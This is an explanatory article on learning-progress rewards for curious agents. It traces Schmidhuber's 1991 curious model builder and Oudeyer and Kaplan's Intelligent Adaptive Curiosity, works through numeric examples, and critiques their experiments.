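# Learning-progress rewards: how curious agents choose which data to learn from

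## What it means to reward an agent for learning

A learning-progress reward is a number that an artificial agent computes for itself and that goes up when the agent gets better at predicting or representing its data. Engineers use such rewards to let a robot or program decide where to look, what to touch or which exercise to practise next, without a person marking any outcome as good. The idea belongs to a wider field called artificial curiosity or intrinsic motivation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who started this line of work, first rewarded a controller for a predictor's errors (1990), but this draws an agent to whatever it cannot predict, including things that nobody could ever predict. In 1991 he rewarded the controller for the predictor's improvements instead, which is supposed to avoid that problem.

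Nearly all of these systems use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) describe its parts in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*. The agent has a set of states, which describe what its sensors and memory currently hold, and a set of actions. A reward function assigns a number to an action in a state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a learning mechanism adjusts the policy to increase future rewards. Most versions also apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

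An agent's reward usually comes from outside, such as a score in a game or the distance to a goal. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) calls this an extrinsic reward, because an expert supplies it for the task. It works badly when rewards are rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must cross rooms and reach objects before it scores anything, and random actions almost never get it that far. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own state, so it can arrive at every step. Some systems use only the intrinsic reward, but many add the two. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) writes the total as the extrinsic reward plus β times the intrinsic one, where β sets how much curiosity counts.

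### A learner and a controller

Schmidhuber (2010) lists four ingredients for a curious agent: an adaptive model of the world, an algorithm that keeps improving the model, an intrinsic reward that measures the improvement, and a separate optimiser that chooses actions to maximise that reward. In practice, the agent consists of a learner, which models data, and a controller, which chooses the data the learner gets next and is rewarded based on the learner's statistics.

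The controller chooses among data streams, which are sources of observations the agent can learn from, such as a camera view, a region of the world or a set of training tasks. *Confidence-based progress-driven self-generated goals for skill acquisition in developmental robots* (Ngo et al., 2013) uses "stream" in much the same sense. Each setting of the environment gives the robot a stream of instances, which are observations whose outcomes the robot tries to predict.

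The learner may predict the next observation, or it may build a representation, a compact code that keeps what matters in raw observations. Representations are useful because, as Aubret and colleagues explain, an agent learns to cross a room far more easily from coordinates than from first-person images.

Because of this split, the controller never sees how good the learner is. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) studies a simplified version in which each action draws one number from one source and updates one predictor. The aim is a low average error across all the predictors, but the controller observes only one source at a time, and each observation is a noisy sample of the quantity the predictor estimates. Any reward the controller receives is therefore a proxy for what the designer cares about. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) treats this problem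 as still unsettled after three decades, since learning progress is an abstract target and both prediction error and its change over time are proxies for it.

### How to measure progress

The basic formula is a subtraction. Take some data D, measure the learner's error on D, train the learner for a while, and measure again:

progress = E(D, before) − E(D, after)

If the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4, progress is 0.4. The error E can be a squared distance between prediction and outcome, a negative log-probability, or the loss of a network that compresses images.

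The earlier and later errors need to be measured on the same data. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that prediction error rises when an agent watches a screen of random images and drops when it looks away. If the agent simply compared its error now with its error a moment ago, regardless of where it was looking, turning from the screen to a blank wall would count as large learning progress even though it had learned nothing.

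Some systems relax the rule and compare different data from the same stream. Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, built software that picks exercises for schoolchildren, and one of their two algorithms takes a child's last d answers on an exercise and subtracts the success rate in the older half from the rate in the newer half. A child who got two of five right and then four of five has a progress of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. (Success goes up as error goes down, so the order of subtraction flips.)

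At the other extreme, an agent can measure progress on one observation, before and after a single training step on it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the 1991 idea in this form and argue that unlearnable observations should on average yield less improvement than learnable ones. They also warn that one sample gives a very noisy estimate. A fixed step size causes a worse problem. Suppose a learner predicts a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each result. If it predicts 0.50 and sees heads, it moves to 0.55. Its error on that flip has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45, which looks like progress of 0.05, yet its expected error on the next flip is still 0.50. The agent will receive an average reward of 0.05 per flip forever. The measure avoids this only if D is large enough to average out the noise, or if the learner stops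 adjusting once it can learn nothing more from the data.

Progress can also be negative, since training on one stream may make the learner worse at another. Designers either subtract such increases in error from the total (signed progress), count them as zero (clipped progress), or count them as gains (absolute progress). If a learner's error on some fixed data goes from 0.5 to 0.2, back to 0.5, and then to 0.2 again, its signed progress is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.3. Without discounting, signed progress equals the first error minus the last, whatever happens in between. The same learner's clipped progress is 0.6 and its absolute progress is 0.9, even though its final error is the same as it was after one round of training.

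The absolute version can be useful because a rising error is a sign that something has changed. A stream may well be worth revisiting if its contents have drifted or the learner has begun to forget them. Linke and colleagues discuss the absolute version as a measure of the amount of learning, but caution that nobody wants to reward predictions for getting worse. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) similarly criticizes a method for choosing training tasks because the absolute difference between the current performance and the closest earlier one can be high without real progress.

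### Three channels

Oudeyer and colleagues illustrate the appeal of rewarding progress with an infant who could try to predict the walls of the room (too easy), the movement of her own hand (hard at first, but learnable) or the colour of the next car to pass the window (new each time, and unlearnable). We can give each option an invented average error. The error is 0.00 for the walls and stays at 1.00 for the cars, however long she watches. For the hand, it starts at 0.80 and halves with each visit. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the agent measures average errors exactly and knows how much reward each option would give next. A real controller has to estimate both.

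| Step | Error reward on offer: wall, hand, cars | Choice | Progress reward on offer: wall, hand, cars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, 0.80, 1.00 | cars | 0.00, 0.40, 0.00 | hand |
| 2 | 0.00, 0.80, 1.00 | cars | 0.00, 0.20, 0.00 | hand |
| 3 | 0.00, 0.80, 1.00 | cars | 0.00, 0.10, 0.00 | hand |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.80, 1.00 | cars | 0.00, 0.05, 0.00 | hand |

After four steps, the agent rewarded for error has collected 4.00 and learned nothing about its hand. The other agent has collected 0.75 and reduced its error on the hand to 0.05. Reducing the noise only delays the problem. If the cars had an error of 0.30, the first agent would choose the hand twice, reducing that error to 0.20, then switch to the cars and stay there.

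An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a source of unlearnable randomness, which researchers call a noisy TV. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) presents this as a thought experiment, in which the agent is drawn to a television showing white noise or to a coin flip, and traces prediction error to four causes. The learner may have seen too few similar examples. The outcome may be random. The learner may lack necessary information or use a class of models too simple for the task. Or training may have failed to find the best model in the class. Only the first cause is a good reason to explore, but a raw error score does not distinguish among the four. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) turned the thought experiment into a real one by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changes the channel.

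Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the point in one line. They reward an agent by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability its model gave to what it then saw. For a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule,

expected surprisal = information gain + remaining randomness

Information gain is what the agent learns from an observation about how the world works. The remaining randomness is the uncertainty that would be left even if the agent knew the world's rules completely. For a coin the agent already knows to be fair, the information gain is zero and the randomness is one bit, so a reward that counts both gives the agent one bit per flip even though it learns nothing. More training does not help, because the randomness does not shrink as the agent learns.

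A progress reward is meant to cancel that second term by subtraction. The randomness adds the same amount to the error before and after training, so the difference is the part of the error that training removed. Bhaskara and Wang call the part that stays the noise floor, and it limits the total reward a learner can get from a stream. A learner that starts at an error of 0.80 on a stream with a floor of 0.30 can earn at most 0.50 there in signed progress, however long it stays. In the table, the error on the cars consists entirely of noise floor.

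### A payoff that shrinks with use

The controller's problem resembles the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in decision theory. A player faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and must spend some money finding the good ones before betting on the best. Clement and colleagues treat the teacher as the player, the learning activities as the machines and the student's progress as the payout.

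A non-stationary bandit is a repeated choice among options whose rewards change over time, unlike an ordinary bandit, whose machines never change. Rewarding learning progress creates one because the player's own learning changes the rewards. Clement and colleagues call the reward non-stationary because an exercise stops giving reward once the student has mastered it. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, says the same of robots that choose activities by progress. The hand channel's reward falls from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.10 and then 0.05 because each improvement leaves less to learn.

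When rewards are falling, a plain average overestimates the next one. Over those four visits, the hand's reward averaged 0.19, but the next will be 0.025. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) instead uses a moving average that gives recent rewards more weight. The new estimate is α times the latest reward plus (1 − α) times the old estimate. With α at 0.5 and a first estimate of 0.40, the estimate after four visits is 0.125, which is closer but still five times the next reward. A larger α makes the estimate follow the decline faster but also makes it more sensitive to measurement noise. The method also occasionally picks a task at random, because a controller that never revisits a stream cannot detect that its reward has changed.

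*Rotting Bandits* (2017) models payoffs that decline in this way by making a machine's average payoff depend on how many times the player has already pulled it. If payoffs never rise and the player knows them in advance, the best policy is to pull the machine with the highest payoff at each round, according to a result in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018). Learning fits this model only in part, because the model assumes that machines are independent and that a machine keeps its value when the player leaves it alone. What a robot learns about its hand may let it start learning from a stream that gave no reward before. And if a single network models every stream, training on one can raise the error on another, so that an old stream becomes rewarding again.

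One test of any such system is whether the agent can earn the reward without useful learning. It can with the coin that yields 0.05 a flip, or by forgetting and relearning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a subtler case, with no noise or forgetting. An agent must identify one world out of sixteen. It can learn all four of the bits that distinguish them at once, or learn three of them one after another and never get the fourth. Its reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities it assigns to the worlds. Learning all four bits at once gives a reward of 1.875, whereas learning three bits separately gives 1 for each, or 3 in total, so the agent gets more reward for learning less. Information gain ranks the options correctly, at four bits against three. The example concerns changes in belief, which are different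 from reductions in error, but it is a reason to be wary of any reward based on the total amount of change.

The other question is whether the choice of stream settles. An agent needs to stay with a stream long enough to learn it, then leave and not return without cause. This is harder with real, noisy measurements than with exact numbers. Once the infant has learned her hand, all three channels offer almost no further progress, so the one that looks best will often be whichever had the luckiest recent sample. The cars are the most likely to look best by luck, because their measurements vary the most by chance.

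## The 1991 curious model builder

Schmidhuber's curious agents began as a pair of neural networks, described in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990). A controller network acts on its surroundings, and a model network learns to predict the controller's next inputs, including pain and reward signals. The controller uses the model to calculate how a small change in its own weights would change the predicted pain.

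If both networks learn at once, the model trains mostly on situations the controller meets, which saves effort. But a controller with a poor model can keep repeating the same useless actions, so the model never gets the data that would correct it. Schmidhuber addressed this by adding some randomness to the controller's actions. He also noted that the set-up could support something like curiosity, by rewarding actions that increase the model's knowledge.

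The reward Schmidhuber worked out that year was the model's prediction error. An extra output unit learned to predict how large the error would be, and the controller looked for actions that would activate this unit. Schmidhuber expected the model to learn whatever the controller showed it, so the error would fall and the controller would get "bored" and turn to something else. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) conceded that this optimistically assumed that a model improves wherever its error is high.

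Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, identified two faults in the scheme. The agent is attracted to unpredictable events, and even without randomness it can be drawn to patterns that are too hard for it to learn soon. Suppose it can choose between a simple pattern with an error of 0.4 and a very complicated one with an error of 0.9. The error reward favors the complicated pattern, where the agent may make no progress for a long time. To learn easy things before hard ones, the agent needs some estimate of how difficult each will be. Schmidhuber argued that the remedy for both faults is to have the agent learn to predict what further learning would achieve.

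### Four networks and a loop

The 1991 system has four parts, each of which was a neural network in the experiment. The world model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. The confidence module takes the same input and predicts how wrong the world model will be, so in this form a high output means low confidence. The controller picks actions. The fourth network estimates the Q-value of each action in each situation, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. These estimates come from Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis.

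In Schmidhuber's design, the confidence module can learn either how often the world model has been wrong on a given input or how large its error tends to be, for the whole prediction or for each component separately. In the experiment, it learned the absolute difference between a single predicted number and the true one. The module has a small learning rate, so its output for an input settles near the average error instead of jumping to the latest error.

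At each time step the system goes through this loop:

1. The controller takes its preferred action with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random one.
2. The world model predicts the result, the agent acts, and the world model trains on what actually happened. The confidence module then trains on the world model's error.
3. The agent computes its reward, which is the change in the confidence module's output plus any external reward.
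4. Q-learning moves the Q-value of the action just taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the situation the agent has reached.
5. The controller adjusts so that it prefers the action with the highest Q-value.

With C for the confidence module's output on the input just seen, the intrinsic reward is

r = C(before its update) − C(after its update)

This is signed progress, measured on the expected error. The controller maximises the expected value of

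r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor. In the usual form of step 4, which uses a learning rate α, the new Q-value is (1 − α) times the old one plus α(r + γU), where U is the highest Q-value in the new situation. (The formula in the 1991 paper subtracts the old Q-value a second time, which looks like a misprint.)

The discounted sum lets the agent pass through states where it learns little to reach one where it can learn more. With γ at 0.9, a single reward of 0.40 three steps away is worth 0.9³ × 0.40, or about 0.29. That is more than the value of staying put for 0.02 per step forever, which is 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.20. A bandit player doesn't face this choice because it can pull any machine at any time.

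In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, still base their definition of curiosity on the features of this loop: a predictor of the environment, updates from current experience, a reward for improvement, and actions chosen for that reward. They argue that language-model agents do not meet this definition if their weights are fixed and they only vary how they sample.

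### What the confidence module adds

Bhaskara and Wang's one-observation measure for the 1991 reward and Elmoznino and colleagues' log-probability version both leave out the confidence module. The original calculates the reward from a slowly changing average of the error, which affects both when the agent is rewarded and what it is rewarded for.

In the earlier example, the error for the infant's hand starts at 0.80 and halves with each visit. Suppose the confidence module starts at the correct value, 0.80, and moves halfway towards each error it receives.

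| Visit | Model's error | Confidence output, before and after | Reward | Model's actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The reward lags behind the agent's learning. The agent gets no reward for the visit on which it learns the most, and by the fifth visit it gets four times the reward that its latest improvement justifies. A smaller learning rate in the confidence module would make the delay longer.

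But averaging removes the coin's average reward, which was 0.05 per flip under the one-observation measure. The confidence module trains on the error the model made before updating, and for a fair coin the average size of that error is 0.50 whatever the model predicts. Once the module's output is close to 0.50, it moves up and down by chance, and the positive and negative rewards cancel on average. Hou and colleagues used a related design in 2025, with a second network that estimates the model's earlier error.

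The agent can still get reward without useful learning, because the reward measures changes in the confidence module, which also has to learn. Schmidhuber's algorithm starts the module with random weights. If its output for the coin starts at 0.90, it will drift down to about 0.50, and the agent will collect roughly 0.40 (ignoring discounting) while the world model learns nothing. The opposite case is probably worse. If the module's output for the hand starts at 0.10, the first visit raises it to 0.45 and gives the agent a penalty of 0.35, which discourages it from returning to the one thing it could learn. These false rewards and penalties are limited, since with a separate entry for each input, the undiscounted total is the module's first output minus its last. But they come early, when the controller is first learning how to act.

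Bhaskara and Wang also object that the reward covers only the transition the agent has just made, so it doesn't discourage the agent from letting the world model get worse at things it learned earlier.

### Predicting the model's own changes

Schmidhuber also proposed a variant that replaces the confidence module with a network called H. After each training step, H learns to predict how much that step changed the world model's output for the same input. The reward is the absolute value of H's prediction.

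The absolute value is necessary because the sign of a change in output shows only its direction. Suppose the model predicts 0.50 and moves a tenth of the way towards the truth. If the truth is 1, the prediction rises by 0.05, and if the truth is 0, it falls by 0.05. Both changes improve the prediction equally, but a signed reward would be positive for the first and negative for the second.

It also matters that the system averages the changes before taking the absolute value. On a fair coin, the model's output rises by about 0.05 after heads and falls by about 0.05 after tails. H changes slowly, so it learns the average change, and both that average and the resulting reward are close to zero. If the system took the absolute value of each change first, the reward would stay at about 0.05 per flip indefinitely. Schmidhuber gives essentially this explanation in his later reviews, where he says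 noise stops being rewarding because its training signals, though they vary wildly, do not change the model much in the long run.

However, H's output will never be exactly zero, and taking the absolute value turns every chance deviation into a small positive reward. A lower learning rate for H reduces these rewards but makes H slower to detect real learning. The agent is also rewarded repeatedly for the same correction if the world model forgets between visits, because the model makes that correction each time the agent returns and H learns to predict it.

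Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes H as learning the expected change in the model's error. In the 1991 paper, however, H is trained on the change in the model's output, which can be large even if the output becomes no more accurate.

### The experiment

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiment, using the version with a confidence module. The agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states, and the world model had to predict the environment's reactions, some of which were random and others fixed. The score was the sum of the squared differences between the model's predictions and the fixed reactions, so random reactions did not count.

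This error fell up to ten times faster with the curiosity reward than with random search. According to Schmidhuber, this was because the agent soon found the states where the model could still improve and concentrated on them, while random search kept visiting states with nothing to learn.

The result is hard to interpret because the six-page paper does not report how much of the world was random. If random search visited all states about equally often and half of them were random, avoiding those would only double the rate of useful observations. The rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from skipping states the model had already learned, or from another difference in training. The paper also omits the number of runs, the learning curves, the network sizes and the learning rates. It refers readers to a technical report for details, but cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, a hobby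 reconstruction, uses an invented set-up because its author could not retrieve the full report. Even so, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an order-of-magnitude cut in learning time, without the "up to".

A more serious problem is that the paper compares curiosity only with random search, although Schmidhuber argued that rewarding improvement is better than rewarding error. A partly random world would have been a good test of the new reward against the 1990 one. Bhaskara and Wang made this comparison 35 years later, though without a confidence module. The paper also gives no results for H.

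The experiment was also probably an easy test for the networks. Schmidhuber mentions ongoing work on networks with hidden units and on inputs that do not give each state its own unit. This suggests that the reported networks behaved much like lookup tables, where learning about one state cannot raise the error on another.

Q-learning assumes that the current observation contains everything the agent needs to choose well, which is rarely true for a robot. It also adjusts slowly when rewards fall, so a state that used to give high rewards keeps a high Q-value until the agent has returned often enough to lower it. Schmidhuber did not consider this a problem in the toy world, where the agent kept updating its estimates from recent experience. He acknowledged that he chose the learning rate heuristically, with no theory behind it.

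### Information gain in 1995

In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) rewarded an agent for information gain, measured as the distance between its beliefs before and after an observation. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that this generally requires inference over every way the world might work, which is usually intractable. Storck's agent avoids this by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and turning the counts into estimated probabilities. The paper tested three measures of how far an observation moves those estimates: the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the absolute change in entropy (how spread out the probabilities are), and the Kullback–Leibler distance (how much one distribution differs from another). The first two measures worked best.

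Under this reward, a coin is worth watching for a while. If half of c tosses have come up heads, the reward for the next toss is 1/(c + 1) on the first measure, or about 0.01 after a hundred tosses. A random state gave the 1991 agent no reward because its model had to predict the outcome, whereas the 1995 model had to learn the odds, which are learnable. The test world had ten states, nine of them fully predictable and one that sent the agent to any of the ten at random. The curious agent did worse than random search for the first 8,192 steps, while it was finding out where it could learn something. It was ahead by step 16,384, and after 262,144 steps its remaining error was 0.35, compared with 1.07 for random search. In a version with 100 states, the curious agent took 26 million steps to learn nearly everything, while random search took 1.6 billion.

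The counting scheme gives no reward for learning a predictable transition, because the first try scores zero by definition and later tries change nothing. It also misses any regularity that does not show up in simple frequencies. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which a short program can produce but which look random to a learner that counts them. This limitation was part of his case for rewarding compression progress instead.

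## A robot that measures progress region by region

The environment in Schmidhuber's 1991 experiment had 100 separate states, so the agent could return to exactly the same situation and measure its error again. A physical robot can rarely do this because its sensor readings and motor settings vary continuously. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, developed Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), a method that sorts a robot's experiences into regions and measures learning progress separately in each.

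### False progress from switching

The regions were meant to fix a fault in the simpler measure mentioned earlier. That measure compares a robot's latest error with the one just before, so it rewards the robot for turning from noise to a blank wall. *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2004) gives the example of a robot that keeps bumping into walls, unable to predict how it will bounce, and then stops to look at the wall.

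The errors in the table below are invented. The error stays at 0.90 for bumping and 0.10 for looking at the wall, however often the robot does either. For moving its own leg, the error starts at 0.80 and halves with each visit.

| Step | Activity | Error | Fall since the previous step | Fall since the last visit to the same activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bumping | 0.90 | – | – |
| 2 | looking | 0.10 | 0.80 | – |
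| 3 | bumping | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 4 | looking | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 5 | moving leg | 0.80 | −0.70 | – |
| 6 | moving leg | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | looking | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

If the robot compares each error with the previous one, it gets its largest rewards for turning to the wall. It gets half as much for improving with its leg, after a penalty of 0.70 for trying the leg. If it compares each error with the last one from the same activity, it gets a reward only for the leg.

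Oudeyer and Kaplan expected a robot with the faulty measure to alternate between unpredictable and predictable situations. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, give the example of a robot that opens and closes its eyes in front of a television showing static. But they use signed progress, so the robot loses 0.80 each time it goes back to the noise, and a round trip earns nothing. With E₀ as the current error and γ as the discount factor, the total reward is

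(E₀ − E₁) + γ(E₁ − E₂) + γ²(E₂ − E₃) + … = E₀ − (1 − γ)(E₁ + γE₂ + γ²E₃ + …)

A robot that planned ahead perfectly would therefore keep its future errors as low as possible by closing its eyes and leaving them closed. Alternating between open and closed eyes would earn more reward only if the reward ignored increases in error or counted them as gains. A robot that sometimes acts at random might still appear to alternate, since every random look at the static would let it earn another reward by closing its eyes. The robot would not learn much in either case. None of the IAC papers from 2004 to 2007 reports an experiment with the faulty measure, so they don't show which behavior occurs.

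### Which earlier systems had the fault

The first IAC paper attributes the fault to its authors' own earlier system. In *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, Kaplan and Oudeyer (2003) had used internal motivations to let an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, develop visual skills from scratch. The first Playground paper also attributes the fault to two other systems, Herrmann, Pawelzik and Geisel's from 2000 and Schmidhuber's from 1991. It claims that researchers had only tested this kind of system in deterministic environments without noise, but this is wrong about the 1991 experiment, where some reactions were random.

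Oudeyer and Kaplan later changed their minds about Schmidhuber. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007), the fullest account of IAC, keeps the other two systems on the list but groups his 1991 design with IAC, because that design compares errors in similar situations. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) credits Schmidhuber with the first way around the problem.

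The later view is correct. Schmidhuber computed the reward by comparing the confidence module's outputs for the same input before and after an update. In the table's example, that output would settle near 0.90 for bumping and 0.10 for looking, and switching between the two activities would not change either value.

The 2007 paper raises other objections to the 1991 design. In a continuous world, two situations are never numerically identical, so the system needs a neural network to generalise from one to another. The network may generalise too far because progress changes quickly from place to place. Comparing errors before and after a single experience is also sensitive to chance. The comparison also fails with a learner that memorises, because its error on a coin flip falls to zero as soon as it has stored the result. The last two objections apply to the formula as the 2007 and 2008 papers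 present it, without the confidence module. The original module averages many errors, all of which the world model made before it learned the outcome.

### How IAC works

At each step, the robot combines its current sensor values and a possible action into one list of numbers, called the sensorimotor context. It predicts what its sensors will register after the action, performs the action, and stores the context with the actual result as an example.

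At first, all the examples belong to a single region. Once a region holds more than a set number of examples, the robot splits it in two at a cut-off value for one of the numbers in the context. It chooses the number and cut-off that make the results within each half as similar as possible, by minimising the sum of the variances of the results in the two halves, each weighted by its number of examples.

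Suppose a region has eight examples, and the result is 1 if the robot sees a toy and 0 if it doesn't. The robot saw the toy in the four examples with its head turned left, but not in the other four. A cut on head angle gives two halves with a variance of 0 each, for a total of 0. A cut on how deeply the robot crouched might leave two hits and two misses in each half, with a variance of 0.25 each and a total of 4 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The robot cuts on head angle because the total is lower, though no one has told it what the head-angle number means.

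Each region has its own predictor, which Oudeyer and colleagues call an expert. In the experiments, each expert finds the stored context in its region most similar to the current one and predicts the same result. Separate experts prevent the robot from forgetting one activity while it practises another.

Each region also keeps a list of its expert's prediction errors. The list grows only when the robot acts in that region, so two consecutive errors may be minutes apart. Progress is

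progress = (average error τ visits ago) − (average error now)

where each average covers a window of recent errors. The 2007 paper typically sets τ to 15 and averages over about 25 errors. The two windows then share ten errors, which cancel out, so the formula compares the latest 15 errors with 15 older ones. If the older errors were all 0.50 and the latest are all 0.20, measured progress is 15 × 0.30 / 25 = 0.18. The expert makes each prediction before it stores the result, so memorising a coin flip earns nothing on average.

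To choose an action, the robot lists candidates, finds the region each would fall into and picks the one in the region where it has recently made the most progress. Sometimes it acts at random instead. The 2007 paper explains how to add Q-learning, but its robots maximise only the next reward, so that delayed rewards don't complicate the results. Unlike the 1991 agent, they won't pass through a dull situation to reach a better one.

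The settings varied a good deal between papers:

| Setting | *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (2004) | *The Playground Experiment* (2004) | *Intrinsic Motivation Systems* (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples before a split | 250 | 50 | apparently 250 |
| Delay τ | 150 | not stated | 15 |
| Errors per average | 150 | not stated | 25 |
| Random actions | 10% | 20% | typically 35%, but 15% in the simulation |

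### A simulated test

The first IAC experiment used a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a movable toy. The robot chose its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, and had to predict its distance to the toy. Pitches in one third of the range made the toy move at random, so the distance was unpredictable. Another third made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. The remaining third made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds, a relationship that was harder to learn but still learnable.

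In the 2007 run, the robot used all sounds equally for the first 250 steps, then mostly those that made the toy jump to the robot, and finally those that made the toy stand still. It rarely used the sounds that made the toy move randomly. The researchers also compared IAC with random actions and with a version that chose the region with the highest expected error. Over 100 repetitions, IAC stopped improving on the sounds that made the toy stand still about 2.6 times sooner than random choice, and at a lower error. Random choice was ahead at first because IAC began with the easy sounds. The test covered only the third of the sound range that the researchers already knew was worth learning.

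### The Playground Experiment

For the physical experiment, the researchers put an AIBO on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and one it could hit. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, strike with a leg ("bashing") or crouch and bite. Two numbers controlled the head, two controlled the strike and one set the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether the robot saw a toy, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. The swing sensor also responded to people walking past.

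The robot had no information about how its actions and sensors were connected. For example, it could detect a successful strike only if it hit the toy while facing it, which random actions almost never achieved. Each action took about a second, and an experiment lasted nearly a day.

The 2007 paper describes one run in detail. After an initial random phase, the robot mostly looked around. It then bit in all directions, and after that bashed, without aiming at the toys. Next it moved its head around the position of one toy, so that the toy went in and out of view. Then it bit the right toy repeatedly, returned to this a little later, and finally bashed the right toy repeatedly. The run in the first Playground paper was similar, except that untargeted biting and bashing came in the same phase. In the last phase of that run, the robot at times aimed the right action at the right toy 30 times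 as often as random choice would have. The researchers divided the run into phases themselves, to make it easier to explain.

The team couldn't do enough runs with the robot to find out how regular the order was, so it recorded several thousand of the robot's actions and their results, trained a model to imitate the surroundings, and ran IAC in this model 200 times. The full sequence appeared in 34% of runs. To count, a run had to start with a period of just looking, and untargeted biting and bashing each had to come before the targeted version. Most runs met the requirement about biting and bashing. Biting usually came before bashing. Every run reached a period of frequent successful biting, but only 78% reached one of frequent successful bashing. In one unusual run, the robot bashed the right toy before it had focused on anything else.

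Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34% high because so many other sequences were possible, but they don't calculate how often the sequence would appear by chance. They also report no simulated Playground runs with random actions or an error reward for comparison. All 200 runs used the same model of one robot's surroundings, so they show how much the order varies with the robot's choices and the model's randomness, but not how much it would vary with different toys or a different room.

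The authors link the order to the number of settings each activity has: two for looking, three for biting (with the head) and four for bashing. This is plausible, but the activities also differ in how often they succeed by chance, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

In a later version, the robot could also make sounds, and a second robot imitated them if the first was looking at it. Oudeyer reports that the first robot typically explored head movements, then touching a toy, then grasping one, and finally vocalising to the other robot. Some runs with the same starting settings reversed stages or produced quite different behaviour. He attributes this partly to small physical differences and chance, and compares the variation to that among children.

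### What the designers fixed in advance

The designers did much of the preparation, though they did not program the robot to bite a particular toy. They chose its three movements and used black-and-white tags on the toys to reduce the camera image to a single yes-or-no signal. They also made sure the toys came to rest before each new action, so the robot never had to remember its earlier actions. They set the splitting rule, the windows and the rate of random actions by hand.

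### Problems with regions

The splitting rule can bring back some of the false progress that IAC was meant to remove. When a region splits, both halves inherit its list of errors so that the robot can estimate their progress immediately. Suppose a region contains equal amounts of two activities with constant errors of 0.90 and 0.10, which average 0.50. After the split, the average falls to 0.10 in the easy half and rises to 0.90 in the hard half, even if the robot learns nothing. With the 2007 settings, the easy half would show false progress for about 40 visits, peaking at 0.24. In the simulated test, the first split separated the easiest sounds from the rest. The error then fell sharply in the easy region and rose in the other. The published explanation is that the robot turned to the easy sounds because of this fall, but the inherited errors would have caused some of both changes.

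The number of regions grows as the robot collects examples. With a limit of 250 examples per region and one action per second, there are more than 300 regions after nearly a day. Oudeyer and colleagues accept that many of them will be hard for a person to interpret. More regions also give the robot more chances to be misled by luck. In a region where the result is a coin flip and the error is 0 or 1, progress measured with the 2007 windows will typically be off by about 0.11 in either direction. The luckiest of twenty such regions will show progress of about 0.20 on average, slightly more than the 0.18 from the real improvement calculated earlier. If the robot chooses that region, new errors soon correct the estimate. But an estimate that is too low in a region worth learning stays uncorrected until the robot happens to go back there.

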